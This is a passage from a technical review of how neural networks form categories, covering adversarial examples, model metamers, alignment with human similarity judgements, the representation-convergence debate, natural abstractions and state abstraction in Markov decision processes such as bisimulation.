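In the more unusual experiment, Guo and colleagues passed a concept from one network to another, using a smaller set of 100 categories. A teacher network learned all 100, and a student learned all but one, such as apples. A third network then learned to translate the teacher's vectors for the 99 shared categories into the student's. The researchers used it to translate the teacher's "apple" vector and gave the result to the student, without changing the student's weights. Over 100 such pairs, each with a different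 category left out, the student's average accuracy on the missing category was 72.9%. Vectors from a language model's table of word meanings, reduced to 20 numbers each, worked about as well. A network trained with these vectors on 99 categories got 74.7% on the one left out.

These results are well above chance but well below the system's results on categories it has trained on. They suggest that separately trained copies arrange their concepts in partly similar ways, since otherwise a translation that fits 99 categories would not help the student with the hundredth. The teacher and student both used the same pretrained image network, which may account for much of the similarity. Guo and colleagues report that the concept vectors correlate weakly but reliably with human judgements and brain activity. So far the design handles only things that can be photographed, and they expect concepts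 such as justice or freedom, which have no fixed appearance, to be harder.

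## How learned categories compare with human ones and with each other

An image-classifying network assigns a class to every possible image, but test photographs cover only a tiny part of that range. A network can therefore score well on them and still group other images very differently from people. To look for such differences, researchers start from one image and search for others that the network treats as the same, or for near-copies that it treats as different.

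The search needs something to say what the right grouping is. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call this the oracle, which is usually a person. If D is the classifier, o is the oracle and x* is an altered version of image x, their two kinds of error are

- a wrong split: o(x) = o(x*) but D(x) ≠ D(x*);
- a wrong merge: o(x) ≠ o(x*) but D(x) = D(x*).

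### Changes people can't see

The best-known wrong splits are adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to make a network fail. In the usual kind, the change is too small for a person to notice, but it changes the network's label. To make one, the attacker keeps the network's weights fixed, calculates how the loss depends on each pixel, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss.

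Such small changes work because there are so many of them. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of the image's values, and every weight has size m. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. If the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction that helps, the score changes by nεm. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically change the score by only √n·εm, which is 388 times less. Real networks often behave much like weighted sums when the input changes only slightly.

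The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training. At each step, the developer finds a change to a training image that makes the network more likely to misclassify it, then trains the network to give the altered image its original label.

### Changes people can't miss

Jacobsen and colleagues showed that image classifiers also make wrong merges on a large scale. They built a network F that loses no information, so that they could run it backwards from its outputs to an image. Its outputs have two parts. The first, z_s, holds one score per class and settles the label. The second, z_n, holds everything else and has no effect on the label. The researchers took the scores from image A and the rest from image B, and computed

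x* = F⁻¹(z_s(A), z_n(B)).

The new image looked like B, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as A for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network was reasonably accurate by the standards of the time. Its top choice was wrong on 29.5% of test images, compared with 24.7% to 30.4% for four other networks. In an ordinary network, which can't run backwards, adjusting the pixels of one image also made its scores nearly match those of a different-looking image.

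The researchers blame the cross-entropy loss. Once a network has found one feature that predicts the label reliably, using others barely lowers the loss. To test this explanation, they took images of handwritten digits and added a single pixel whose position indicated the digit. A standard network made no errors in training, but when they removed only the pixel, it got 73.8% of the images wrong. In a similar test, they gave each digit its own background texture in training. When they shuffled the textures afterwards, the error rate was 87.8%, close to the 90% expected from guessing.

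Their remedy adds a second classifier, trained to predict the label from z_n, and trains the main network to make that classifier fail. This pushes information about the digit into the scores. In the reversible network, errors fell from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel test and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture test, but these rates are still too high for practical use.

### Why reducing one error can increase the other

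Adversarial training trains a network to give the same label to every input within some distance ε of a training image. This is safe only if the true class doesn't change within that distance. In a simple example, images lie along a line, and the true boundary between two classes is at 0. One training image is at 1, and the nearest one from the other class is at −5. With ε = 0.5, the training does no harm. With ε = 2, it trains the network to give the first image's label to everything between −1 and 3, including the points between −1 and 0, which belong to the other class.

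Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to resist small changes to an image were more vulnerable than undefended ones to edits that changed the image's true class but not the label the classifier gave it.

Choosing a better ε does not fully solve the problem, because distance between pixel values is a poor guide to what matters. The warehouse robot should ignore a failed lamp, even though it changes almost every pixel in the robot's view, but it should notice a hazard label on a distant parcel, even though the label might cover only a few dozen pixels.

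### Model metamers

Two physically different stimuli are metamers if a sensory system responds to them identically. The classic example is two mixtures of different wavelengths of light that look the same colour. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to networks. If a network groups images as people do, any image that produces the same response in the network as a photograph of a dog should look like a dog to a person.

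They made each metamer as follows:

1. Feed a natural image to the network and record its activations A at a chosen layer.
2. Start a new image as random noise and record its activations A′ at the same layer.
3. Adjust the pixels of the new image, with the network's weights fixed, to reduce ‖A − A′‖/‖A‖. Repeat for 24,000 steps.
4. Keep the result only if its activations match the original's better than those of random pairs of training images, on each of three measures, and the network gives both the same label.

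A match at one layer carries over to all later layers, but earlier layers may respond differently. The method therefore shows what the network has discarded by a given layer.

Feather and colleagues used 400 natural images, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, chair and knife. Online participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. People got 89% of natural images right in an earlier laboratory version of the task, and the online participants did at least as well.

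Metamers from early layers looked much like the originals, and for most networks people recognised them fully. Recognition fell with depth in all ten standard vision networks, to near chance at the last layers. Many of the late metamers looked like noise. People's wrong answers to them had no detectable pattern, so the images didn't seem to even hint at the right category. The networks still labelled them correctly. Networks trained to recognise spoken words gave the same result, with metamers that sounded like noise.

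The researchers then tried several ways of making the metamers more recognisable:

| Change | Effect on human recognition |
|---|---|
| Training on paired views instead of labels | Some gains at middle layers, still near chance at the last |
| Training on restyled images, to reduce reliance on texture | None |
| Training on randomly perturbed images | Much less than from adversarial training |
| Adversarial training | Clear gain at deep layers, but still below natural images |
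| Blurring activations before shrinking them, so that fine detail doesn't turn into false coarse patterns | Large gain at middle layers, little at the last |
| Forcing the metamers themselves to be smooth | Some gain, less than from adversarial training |

The failure of training on paired views is surprising, because contrastive and similar methods train networks directly for particular invariances. The networks learn those invariances, but also many unintended ones. Noise images never occur in training, so the loss does not penalize a network for representing them like images of dogs.

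Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable in Feather and colleagues' test, but made wrong merges worse in Jacobsen's. These results need not conflict, because Jacobsen searched close to natural images, where adversarial training teaches networks to be invariant, while Feather and colleagues started from noise, far from natural images. Robustness doesn't seem to explain the gain in recognisability. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (the correlation was 0.31). Two modified versions of an older network, AlexNet, were equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of the one with blurring much more often.

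Other networks usually couldn't recognise metamers generated from a standard network's late stages either, and those they did recognise were largely the ones people recognised. Many of the unwanted merges are therefore peculiar to one network rather than required by the task. People might have peculiar merges of their own, but checking would require access to the activity of a whole brain, which nobody currently has. Feather and colleagues doubt that such merges are unavoidable, because fairly simple changes to the networks removed some of them.

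### Matching people's categories

Another approach is to train networks on human judgements of similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in 2025, use the odd-one-out task. A person sees three images and picks the one that fits least well with the others. If s(i, j) is the similarity of images i and j in a network, the usual model of this choice gives

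P(k is the odd one out) = exp s(i, j) / [exp s(i, j) + exp s(i, k) + exp s(j, k)].

If a cat and a dog have similarity 2 and a lorry has similarity 0 to both, the lorry is the odd one out with probability 0.79. In a fully collapsed classifier, all three class averages are equally far apart, so each image is the odd one out with probability one third, even if the classifier labels all three correctly.

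Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a "teacher" network to human similarity judgements, used it to simulate a much larger set of judgements, and trained other vision networks to agree with those. They then tested the networks on Levels, a new set of human judgements they collected, which ranges from broad distinctions to fine ones. The retrained networks agreed better with people, and were also better at learning new categories from a few examples and at handling unfamiliar kinds of image. The last two improvements matter more, because networks trained to imitate human judgements ought to agree better with people. They suggest that human category structure contains information that labels leave out.

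For language models, Shani and colleagues compared categories by how well they trade compression against meaning, in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025). Someone who hears about a large brown Labrador barking near a playground may remember only a big scary dog near some children. The memory is shorter, but it loses the breed. For N equally common items sorted into groups of sizes n_c, the paper's cost is

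[log₂N − Σ (n_c/N) log₂n_c] + β · (average squared distance from each item to the centre of its group).

The first part is the number of bits the grouping preserves about which item it was. With eight animals, this is 0 bits for a single group, 1 bit for two groups of four and 3 bits if every animal has its own group. The second part is the detail lost by replacing each item with its group's average, and β sets the relative weight of the two parts.

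Shani and colleagues compared language models' categories with human ones, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic experiments on typicality and membership by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. They clustered the models' vectors for the same words, and the clusters matched the human categories well above chance. The match was weaker within categories, where the items that people rate as typical were often not the ones closest to the category's name in the model. The models' clusters also scored better than the human categories on a measure of efficient compression. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models compress aggressively while people keep richer and more flexible concepts.

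That last interpretation needs care because a clustering algorithm forms groups with little spread in the model's own space, which gives it an advantage over human categories on any cost that measures spread there. People also need categories for acting and talking, and the cost does not measure how well categories serve either purpose. Shani and colleagues call their measures a proxy that does not capture all of human abstraction.

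### Do separately trained networks converge?

Feather's networks agreed about photographs but not about one another's metamers. Networks may still be becoming more alike on natural inputs, however they respond to noise, and Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that they are in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks with different training data, objectives and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and they name this hypothesis after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

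Activations from two networks aren't directly comparable, because they may have different lengths and nothing ties the third number in one to the third number in the other. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs each network places close together. For each of n inputs, they list the k nearest neighbours in each network and count the overlap:

score = average over inputs of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

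If the two networks share, on average, two of an input's ten nearest neighbours, the score is 0.2. When a vision model is compared with a language model, the inputs are photographs and their captions, so the score measures how often photographs that are neighbours in the vision model have captions that are neighbours in the language model.

Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of tasks had more similar representations than the weak ones did. Using captioned images from Wikipedia, they also found that better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models, in a roughly linear relationship. They suggest three reasons: fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and deep networks tend to settle on simple solutions. They acknowledge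 that different senses carry different information; touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

Most of the dispute since then has been about measurement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks' representations are unrelated. One such score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, CKA makes a table of the similarities between every pair of inputs. It then centres the two tables and takes the cosine of the angle between them. When activations have many more dimensions than there are inputs, random activations are almost all at right angles to each other. Each table is then large on the diagonal and close to zero elsewhere, so any two tables look alike. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper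 networks have more pairs, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and repeating the whole procedure for each shuffle, including the search for the best layers. They convert a raw score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where τ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed. Scores below τ become zero. With τ = 0.40, for example, a raw score of 0.50 becomes 0.17. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that networks come to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart inputs are, and they name this weaker claim after Aristotle.

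Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. Huh and colleagues used only 1,024 captioned images, and in a set that small, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among up to 15 million images. In a set that large, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make for a language model. The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while the overlap between models that work with the same type of input stayed stable. The trend towards more overlap in better language models also levelled off in recent ones.

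The drop is weaker evidence of disagreement between the models than it seems, because the second test is far stricter. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 items but the closest 0.00007% of 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours, k, to 1% of the collection, the overlap held steady as the collection grew. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

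*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) connects all the inputs in each network with the shortest possible set of links and checks whether the links agree between networks. It reports that this structure converges across the whole collection of inputs, not only within small neighbourhoods.

Shi, Han and colleagues (October 2026) argue in their reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*, that these studies disagree partly because they use different tests, which they rank by strength. Two networks that agree on all distances must also agree on the order of distances, and therefore on every set of neighbours, but the reverse does not hold. Under the Platonic hypothesis, networks should agree on tests near the top of this ranking, but the evidence for it comes from tests near the bottom. They also find that about 88% of the links You and colleagues' method identifies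 as shared by vision and language models are links to nearest neighbours, so the method adds little new evidence.

Shi and colleagues dispute that Gröger and colleagues have ruled out the stronger claim. Correcting the best score over all layers can remove a real trend, because the chance level rises with the effective number of dimensions. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between score and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its direction. The current evidence best supports the view that capable networks agree on coarse categories, but whether their overall geometry converges is unsettled.

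If models do converge, it's still unclear what they converge on, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus. Huh and colleagues offer an answer for idealised contrastive learners. The similarity these learners assign to two observations a and b approaches log[P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))] plus a constant, where the log term measures how much more often a and b occur together than chance would predict. But this result assumes that each observation corresponds to exactly one underlying event, which isn't true of captions and photographs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that agreement between models doesn't show that they represent a single underlying reality. That seems right, since networks trained on data with the same gaps could agree because they make the same mistakes. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes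 the question of convergence as largely unexplored for networks that predict the effects of actions.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, had earlier proposed a related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that only a little information about any part of the world matters far away, which makes some summaries more useful than others, so many kinds of learner will arrive at much the same concepts. This is an empirical claim, but *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when two learners' concepts must be translatable.

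Suppose two learners predict the same observations, X₁ and X₂, with the same probabilities, but explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- mediation: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common;
- redundancy: Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with an unknown bias. Once the bias is known, one batch gives no further information about the other. Either batch alone is also enough to estimate the bias, with a typical error of about 1.4 percentage points if the coin lands heads 70% of the time. With batches of ten flips, the error is about 14 points, so redundancy mostly fails.

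If one learner's variable Λ_A is redundant and the other's variable Λ_B mediates, the theorem guarantees that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B. In the exact case, Λ_A can be worked out from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ_B, Λ_A must be independent of itself given Λ_B. Only a constant is independent of itself, so fixing Λ_B also fixes Λ_A. If both variables are natural latents, each is a function of the other, and the two learners have the same concept under different names. Wentworth and Lorell also show that the conditions are necessary for such a guarantee and extend the result to approximate cases like the coin.

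The theorem assumes much of what the hypothesis would need to establish, because both learners must already make the same predictions about the same parts of the world. Many sets of observations have no natural latent, and the theorem doesn't show that training a network would find one where it exists. Wentworth and Lorell give only an informal reason to expect that it would, namely that a system with limited capacity will tend to keep the smallest summary that still links its observations.

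The redundancy condition suggests why image and text models might agree only on broad categories. A photograph of a car and its caption usually both show that the subject is a car. But only the photograph shows the car's angle, and the year it was made may appear only in the caption, so neither detail can be part of a natural latent of the two.

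## When two states can be merged without harming a plan

A robot that plans its route needs to group states in a way that preserves where its actions lead and what rewards they bring. A grouping that doesn't is unsafe to act on, even if it matches people's categories or another network's. For Markov decision processes, where each action in a state has a reward and a probability of leading to each next state, researchers have worked out exactly which groupings preserve both.

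A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the robot can expect from there on, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is two steps away counts as 0.81. The optimal value V*(s) is the most that any policy can achieve from state s, and it satisfies

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ],

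where r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all next states.

### Bisimulation

An equivalence relation on the states is a bisimulation if any two states s and s′ in the same class satisfy two conditions for every action a:

- equal rewards: r(s, a) = r(s′, a);
- equal chances of reaching each class C: P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a), where P(C | s, a) adds up the probabilities of all the states in C.

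The second condition refers to the classes that the relation itself creates, so one has to propose a grouping before checking it. A grouping that puts every state in its own class always passes. In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first presented in 2004), Ferns, Panangaden and Precup call two states bisimilar if the largest relation that passes puts them in the same class.

Bisimilar states have equal optimal values, and the proof follows a standard way of computing V*. Start with an estimate of 0 for every state. Put the estimates into the right-hand side of the equation above to get new ones, and repeat. The estimates converge to V*. At the start, bisimilar states have the same estimate. If they still do after n rounds, write Vₙ(C) for the estimate that the members of class C share. The next estimate for s is

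maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(C | s, a) Vₙ(C) ],

with the sum now over classes. Every term is the same for any state bisimilar to s, so the estimates stay equal in every round and in the limit. The part inside the brackets is also equal for each action separately, so the best action in one state is the best in the other. A planner can solve a smaller problem that has one state per class, and its solution is optimal in the original.

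### A corridor with six states

Suppose the warehouse robot works in corridors with three positions: left, middle and dock. The walls are grey in some corridors and blue in others, which makes six states. The robot can move left, move right or stay, and moving against an end wall leaves it where it is. It earns 1 each time it chooses to stay at the dock, and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the dock is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the middle 9 and the left 8.1.

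An algorithm called partition refinement finds the classes by starting with too few and splitting them:

1. Group the states by reward. Staying pays only at the dock, so there are two classes, one with the two dock states and one with the other four.
2. Check whether the members of each class reach every class with the same probabilities. Moving right always takes the robot from the middle to the dock class, but never from the left. The class of four therefore splits into two left states and two middle states.
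3. Check again. Each action now takes both members of a class to the same class, so the three classes are stable and the algorithm stops.

The algorithm has dropped wall colour even though nobody specified that colour is irrelevant. Dean, Givan and Leach note in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first published in 1997) that it always ends with the same smallest set of classes, regardless of the order of the splits. The more irrelevant detail there is, the more states can be merged. In *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (2020), Biza, Platt and colleagues use a grid of 30 rows and 3 columns where the agent is rewarded only in the right-hand column. The 90 cells reduce to three states, one per column.

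A grouping is safe only for the rewards it takes into account. Suppose staying at the dock now gives a reward of 2 in blue corridors and 1 in grey ones. The algorithm first splits the two dock states. The two middle states then lead to different classes, so it splits them next, and then it splits the two left states for the same reason. All six states are separate again, and a robot that had merged them by position could not tell which dock gave the higher reward.

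### Grouping by the best action

One shortcut is to merge states that have the same best action. In the original corridor, the robot should move right from both the left and the middle, and stay at the dock. Merging the left and the middle gives two classes instead of three, which are enough to write down the best policy.

Merging the left and middle positions fails once the goal moves. Suppose the robot earns its reward for staying in the middle. It should move right from the left position but stay put in the middle, and the merged class allows only one action for both. If that action is to move right, the robot drives past the goal to the dock, comes back, and drives past it again. If the action is to stay, a robot that starts on the left never leaves. The three classes from partition refinement still work, because the new reward also depends only on position.

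Biza and colleagues criticise an earlier neural method for learning its abstract states by predicting an expert's actions, because those states could represent the policies it had trained on but couldn't be used to plan new tasks. Grouping states by what matters to the best behaviour can still help when the next task is similar enough. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* proposes using policies learned in one domain to find irrelevant features, then ignoring those features in other domains with a similar structure.

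### Five conditions, from finest to coarsest

Some useful conditions for merging states are less strict than bisimulation but stricter than grouping by best action. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) describes five types of abstraction, and a grouping that meets one condition in the table also meets all those below it. Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Q^π(s, a) is the same except that the robot follows policy π afterwards. In the first two rows, "policies" means those that treat merged states alike.

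| Type | Merges two states only if | What planning keeps | What Q-learning keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance (bisimulation) | rewards and chances of reaching each class are equal for every action | the optimal policy, the value of every policy, and the dynamics | converges to Q* |
| Q^π-irrelevance | every action has equal value under every policy | the optimal policy and the value of every policy | converges to Q* |
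| Q*-irrelevance | every action has equal optimal value | the optimal policy and Q* | converges to Q* |
| a*-irrelevance | they share a best action and its value | the optimal policy and V* | may never settle if the robot's behaviour keeps changing |
| π*-irrelevance | they share a best action | may choose a worse policy | may settle on a worse policy |

In the corridor, the first four conditions all give the same three classes, and only the last merges left with middle. In other problems, the first four can give different classes. If one state gives a reward of 0.9 now and another gives a reward of 1 a step later, they have the same value at γ = 0.9, but they aren't bisimilar. Two states can also share a best action and its value while a wrong action lowers the return much more in one than in the other. Merging them satisfies a*-irrelevance but not Q*-irrelevance.

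Planning fails only in the last row because a planner builds a merged state by averaging its members, with weights w(s) that add up to 1. If the members share a best action and have the same V*, the merged state's value for action a is Σ w(s) Q*(s, a), which equals V* for the shared best action. Any other action can reach V* only if it is optimal in every member, so the planner never picks a suboptimal action.

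When merged states have different values, using their average can make a planner choose badly in states outside the merged group. Suppose waiting is the only action in each of two loading bays, and it brings a reward of 10 in the first bay and 0 in the second. Because the bays share a best action, π*-irrelevance merges them into one state with a value of 5. A robot that can either go to the second bay or take a certain reward of 3 elsewhere will choose the bay and get nothing.

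Q-learning learns from experience instead of a known model. After each step, it moves its estimate for the state and action towards the reward it received plus γ times its best estimate for the next state. If merged states have the same Q*, it doesn't matter which of them the robot was in, because the target is the same on average. Under a*-irrelevance, the targets for the inferior actions differ between the merged states. The estimates then depend on which of these states the robot visits most, and the robot's pattern of visits changes as it learns.

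In *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Jiang (2019) consider a learner that starts with a guess at the values that is constant within each class, then updates it once with the equation for V*, keeping a separate result for each action. They prove that the results are constant within each class for every such guess exactly when the grouping is a bisimulation. For example, if left and middle are merged, the guess could be 0 for both and 10 for the dock. After one update, moving right is worth 0 from the left and 9 from the middle, so a table with a single entry for the two can't hold both numbers. A Q*-irrelevant grouping can represent the final answer but may be unable to represent guesses along the way. Chen and Jiang note that a learner can still reach that answer from recorded data if it has enough examples of every state and action.

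### Interchangeable objects

Five boxes, labelled A to E, can be placed in ten slots in 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 ways. If the boxes are identical, all that matters is which slots are full, which leaves 252 possibilities. Each of these appears 5! = 120 times among the labelled arrangements, so a robot that keeps the labels has to learn the same thing 120 times.

Whether bisimulation removes these wrong splits depends on how the designer names the actions. "Take the box from slot 3" has the same effect whichever box is there, so bisimulation merges the arrangements. "Take box A" may empty slot 3 in one arrangement and slot 7 in another, so bisimulation keeps the arrangements separate. It does this even though "take box B" in the second arrangement would have the same effect as "take box A" in the first.

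MDP homomorphisms, which Ravindran and Barto introduced, allow such relabelling. A homomorphism has a map f from states to abstract states, and a second map gₛ from actions to abstract actions, which can be different in each state s. It requires

r(s, a) = r̄(f(s), gₛ(a)) and P(f⁻¹(x) | s, a) = P̄(x | f(s), gₛ(a))

for every state s, action a and abstract state x. Here r̄ and P̄ are the rewards and probabilities of the smaller problem, and f⁻¹(x) is the set of original states that f sends to x. If g is the same in every state and keeps all the actions distinct, this is bisimulation again.

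In the corridor with its goal in the middle, the left position and the dock are mirror images. Moving right leads to the goal from the left position but into the wall from the dock, so bisimulation needs three classes. A homomorphism needs only two because it relabels the actions as "towards the middle" and "away from the middle".

*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) uses walking as an everyday example. "Advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left foot is planted, and the left leg when the right foot is planted.

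### When no two states match exactly

Tiny differences in probability can stop states from being exactly bisimilar. Suppose the robot's wheels sometimes slip when it moves right from the middle, so that it reaches the dock with probability 0.90 in grey corridors and 0.89 in blue ones. The two middle states are no longer bisimilar. The two left states and the two dock states now lead to different classes, so they split as well, and the model is back to six states. As Ferns and colleagues point out, the probabilities in such models usually come from experiments or estimates, so tiny differences will appear even where the true probabilities are equal.

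Dean and colleagues also allow states to be merged when they are only approximately equivalent, meaning that their rewards and their probabilities of reaching each class differ by at most ε. The merged model then has a range for each reward and probability instead of a single number. With ε = 0.01, the corridor keeps its three classes, and the probability of reaching the dock from the middle is between 0.89 and 0.90. This puts the optimal value of the middle between 8.890 and 8.901. A planner can choose the policy with the best worst case, which guarantees a value of at least 8.890 from the middle in the original problem.

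Because closeness isn't transitive, a state may be within ε of two others that are too far apart to share a class. Dean and colleagues' algorithm must group the state with one or the other, and this affects later splits. A larger ε can even produce more classes than a smaller one, though never more than the exact method would.

Ferns and colleagues measure instead how far two states are from being bisimilar. With rewards between 0 and 1, and their suggested weights, the distance between s and s′ satisfies

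d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ (1 − γ) |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ W(s, s′, a) ].

W compares the two distributions over next states. If one distribution is piles of earth and the other is holes, W is the least total work needed to fill the holes, where moving an amount p from state u to state v takes p·d(u, v) work. Because W depends on d, the distance appears on both sides of the equation, and one can compute it by setting d to zero for every pair of states and updating it repeatedly. The distance is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar, and it never exceeds 1.

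In the corridor with slipping wheels, the distance m between the two middle states depends mostly on what happens when the robot moves right. Of the probability, 0.89 pairs a grey dock with a blue dock (distance 0.9m), 0.10 pairs the two middle states (distance m), and the remaining 0.01 pairs a dock with a middle state (distance 1). Then

m = 0.9 × (0.89 × 0.9m + 0.10m + 0.01 × 1),

which gives m ≈ 0.048. Ferns and colleagues prove that optimal values can differ by at most d/(1 − γ), or 0.48 here. The actual difference is 0.011. The metric overstates it because it allows for the action sequences that would separate the states most, including ones that no sensible robot would choose.

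A related metric also lets the matched actions differ, as homomorphisms do. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026) describe it in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* as a game played on a pair of states. A challenger picks one of the states and an action in it. A matcher picks an action in the other state and pairs up the possible next states. The challenger scores the difference between the two rewards, and play continues from the next pair. The distance between the two original states is the challenger's total score when both play as well as possible.

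The game also gives a well-defined distance for problems without discounting, where the older definition fails. At γ = 1, if two states differ only in an irrelevant wall colour, the equation sets their distance equal to the distance between two more such states, and any number satisfies this. Other distances are infinite. In the original corridor, for example, a robot that stays on the left falls behind one at the dock by 1 at every step, without end. If the matcher can answer "stay" with "move right", it catches up in two steps and the distance is 2. Zurek and colleagues work out which features of a problem keep the distances finite.

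### How much a plan can lose

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, study planning in environments where no two situations are exactly alike. The standard bound on the loss starts from merged states whose Q* values differ by at most ε for every action. Averaging the members makes each value wrong by at most ε. These errors feed back, discounted, into the values of earlier states, and in total they come to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). If every action's value is off by that much, the planner may choose an action that is worse than the best by twice as much, and it may do so at every step. The total loss is therefore at most

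2ε / (1 − γ)².

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 2, and the highest possible value is 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 200, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible value is only 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 with γ = 0.99, ε would have to be at most 0.00005.

This bound describes the worst case, and merging often loses much less value. In the corridor with slipping wheels, merging the two colours loses no value, because the best actions are the same in both. Ferns and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for a different quantity, the gap between the value of a cluster and the values of its members. When they tested their bound on a 25-cell grid, it became looser as γ grew.

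### The cost of finding the smallest grouping

In his thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Abel says an abstraction should preserve near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn and construct, and reduce the time needed for planning or learning. These requirements can conflict, because finding the best grouping may take longer than solving the original problem.

Finding an exact bisimulation is manageable if the states can be listed. Ferns and colleagues report that partition refinement takes on the order of |A||S|³ operations for |S| states and |A| actions. But designers often describe states by variables, such as whether each slot is full, and 30 yes-or-no variables already give more than a billion states. Dean and colleagues' algorithm handles these as logical formulas without listing them, but the problem is then NP-hard, so no known method solves every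 case in a reasonable time. Allowing some slack also makes the search harder, because deciding whether there is an ε-partition with at most a given number of classes is NP-complete, even when the smallest one is of manageable size. Biza and colleagues say that finding the most compressed bisimulation is NP-hard, which is too strong when the bisimulation is exact and the states are listed.

### Compressing states and actions together

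Rosas treats the choice of grouping as a problem in rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that asks how few bits can describe something to a given accuracy. An encoder turns each state s and action a into an abstract state s̄ and an abstract action ā, possibly at random. A decoder then picks a real state and action to stand for each abstract pair. The method minimises

I(s̄; s) + λ I(ā; s, a | s̄) + β · (average distortion).

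The first term is the number of bits the abstract state keeps about the real one, and the second is the number of further bits the abstract action keeps. Distortion measures how much the reward and the next states change when the abstract version replaces the original. A larger β gives a finer abstraction, and λ sets the penalty for keeping information about actions.

Rosas also proves that the error in the estimated optimal values is at most

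(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The learning error is how far the robot still is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error is the most distortion the simplification can introduce. If these are 0.5 and 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 6. Further learning at the same coarseness can't bring the bound below 1. The robot should therefore start with a coarse abstraction and move to a finer one once the learning error is about as small as the abstraction error.

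Rosas tested this rule on three standard small tasks: finding a way through four rooms, driving passengers in a taxi, and fetching a key to open a door. The table gives the share of state-action pairs that each method keeps. For the adaptive method, the share is taken from the first check where its policy was optimal.

| Task | Exact bisimulation | MDP homomorphism | Adaptive method (states × actions) |
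|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 100% | 95.2% | 31.8% (36.8% × 86.4%) |
| Taxi | 100% | 33.3% | 15.9% (66.5% × 23.9%) |
| DoorKey | 100% | 20.1% | 13.3% (37.3% × 35.7%) |

Exact bisimulation merged nothing in any of the tasks. The adaptive method saved mostly on states in Four Rooms and mostly on actions in Taxi, where picking up and dropping off matter only in a few places. Its percentages aren't quite comparable with the others, because they are calculated by converting bits of information into an equivalent number of pairs instead of counting classes. It also had an easier task, because it needs only a policy that works, while the exact methods preserve the value of every action.

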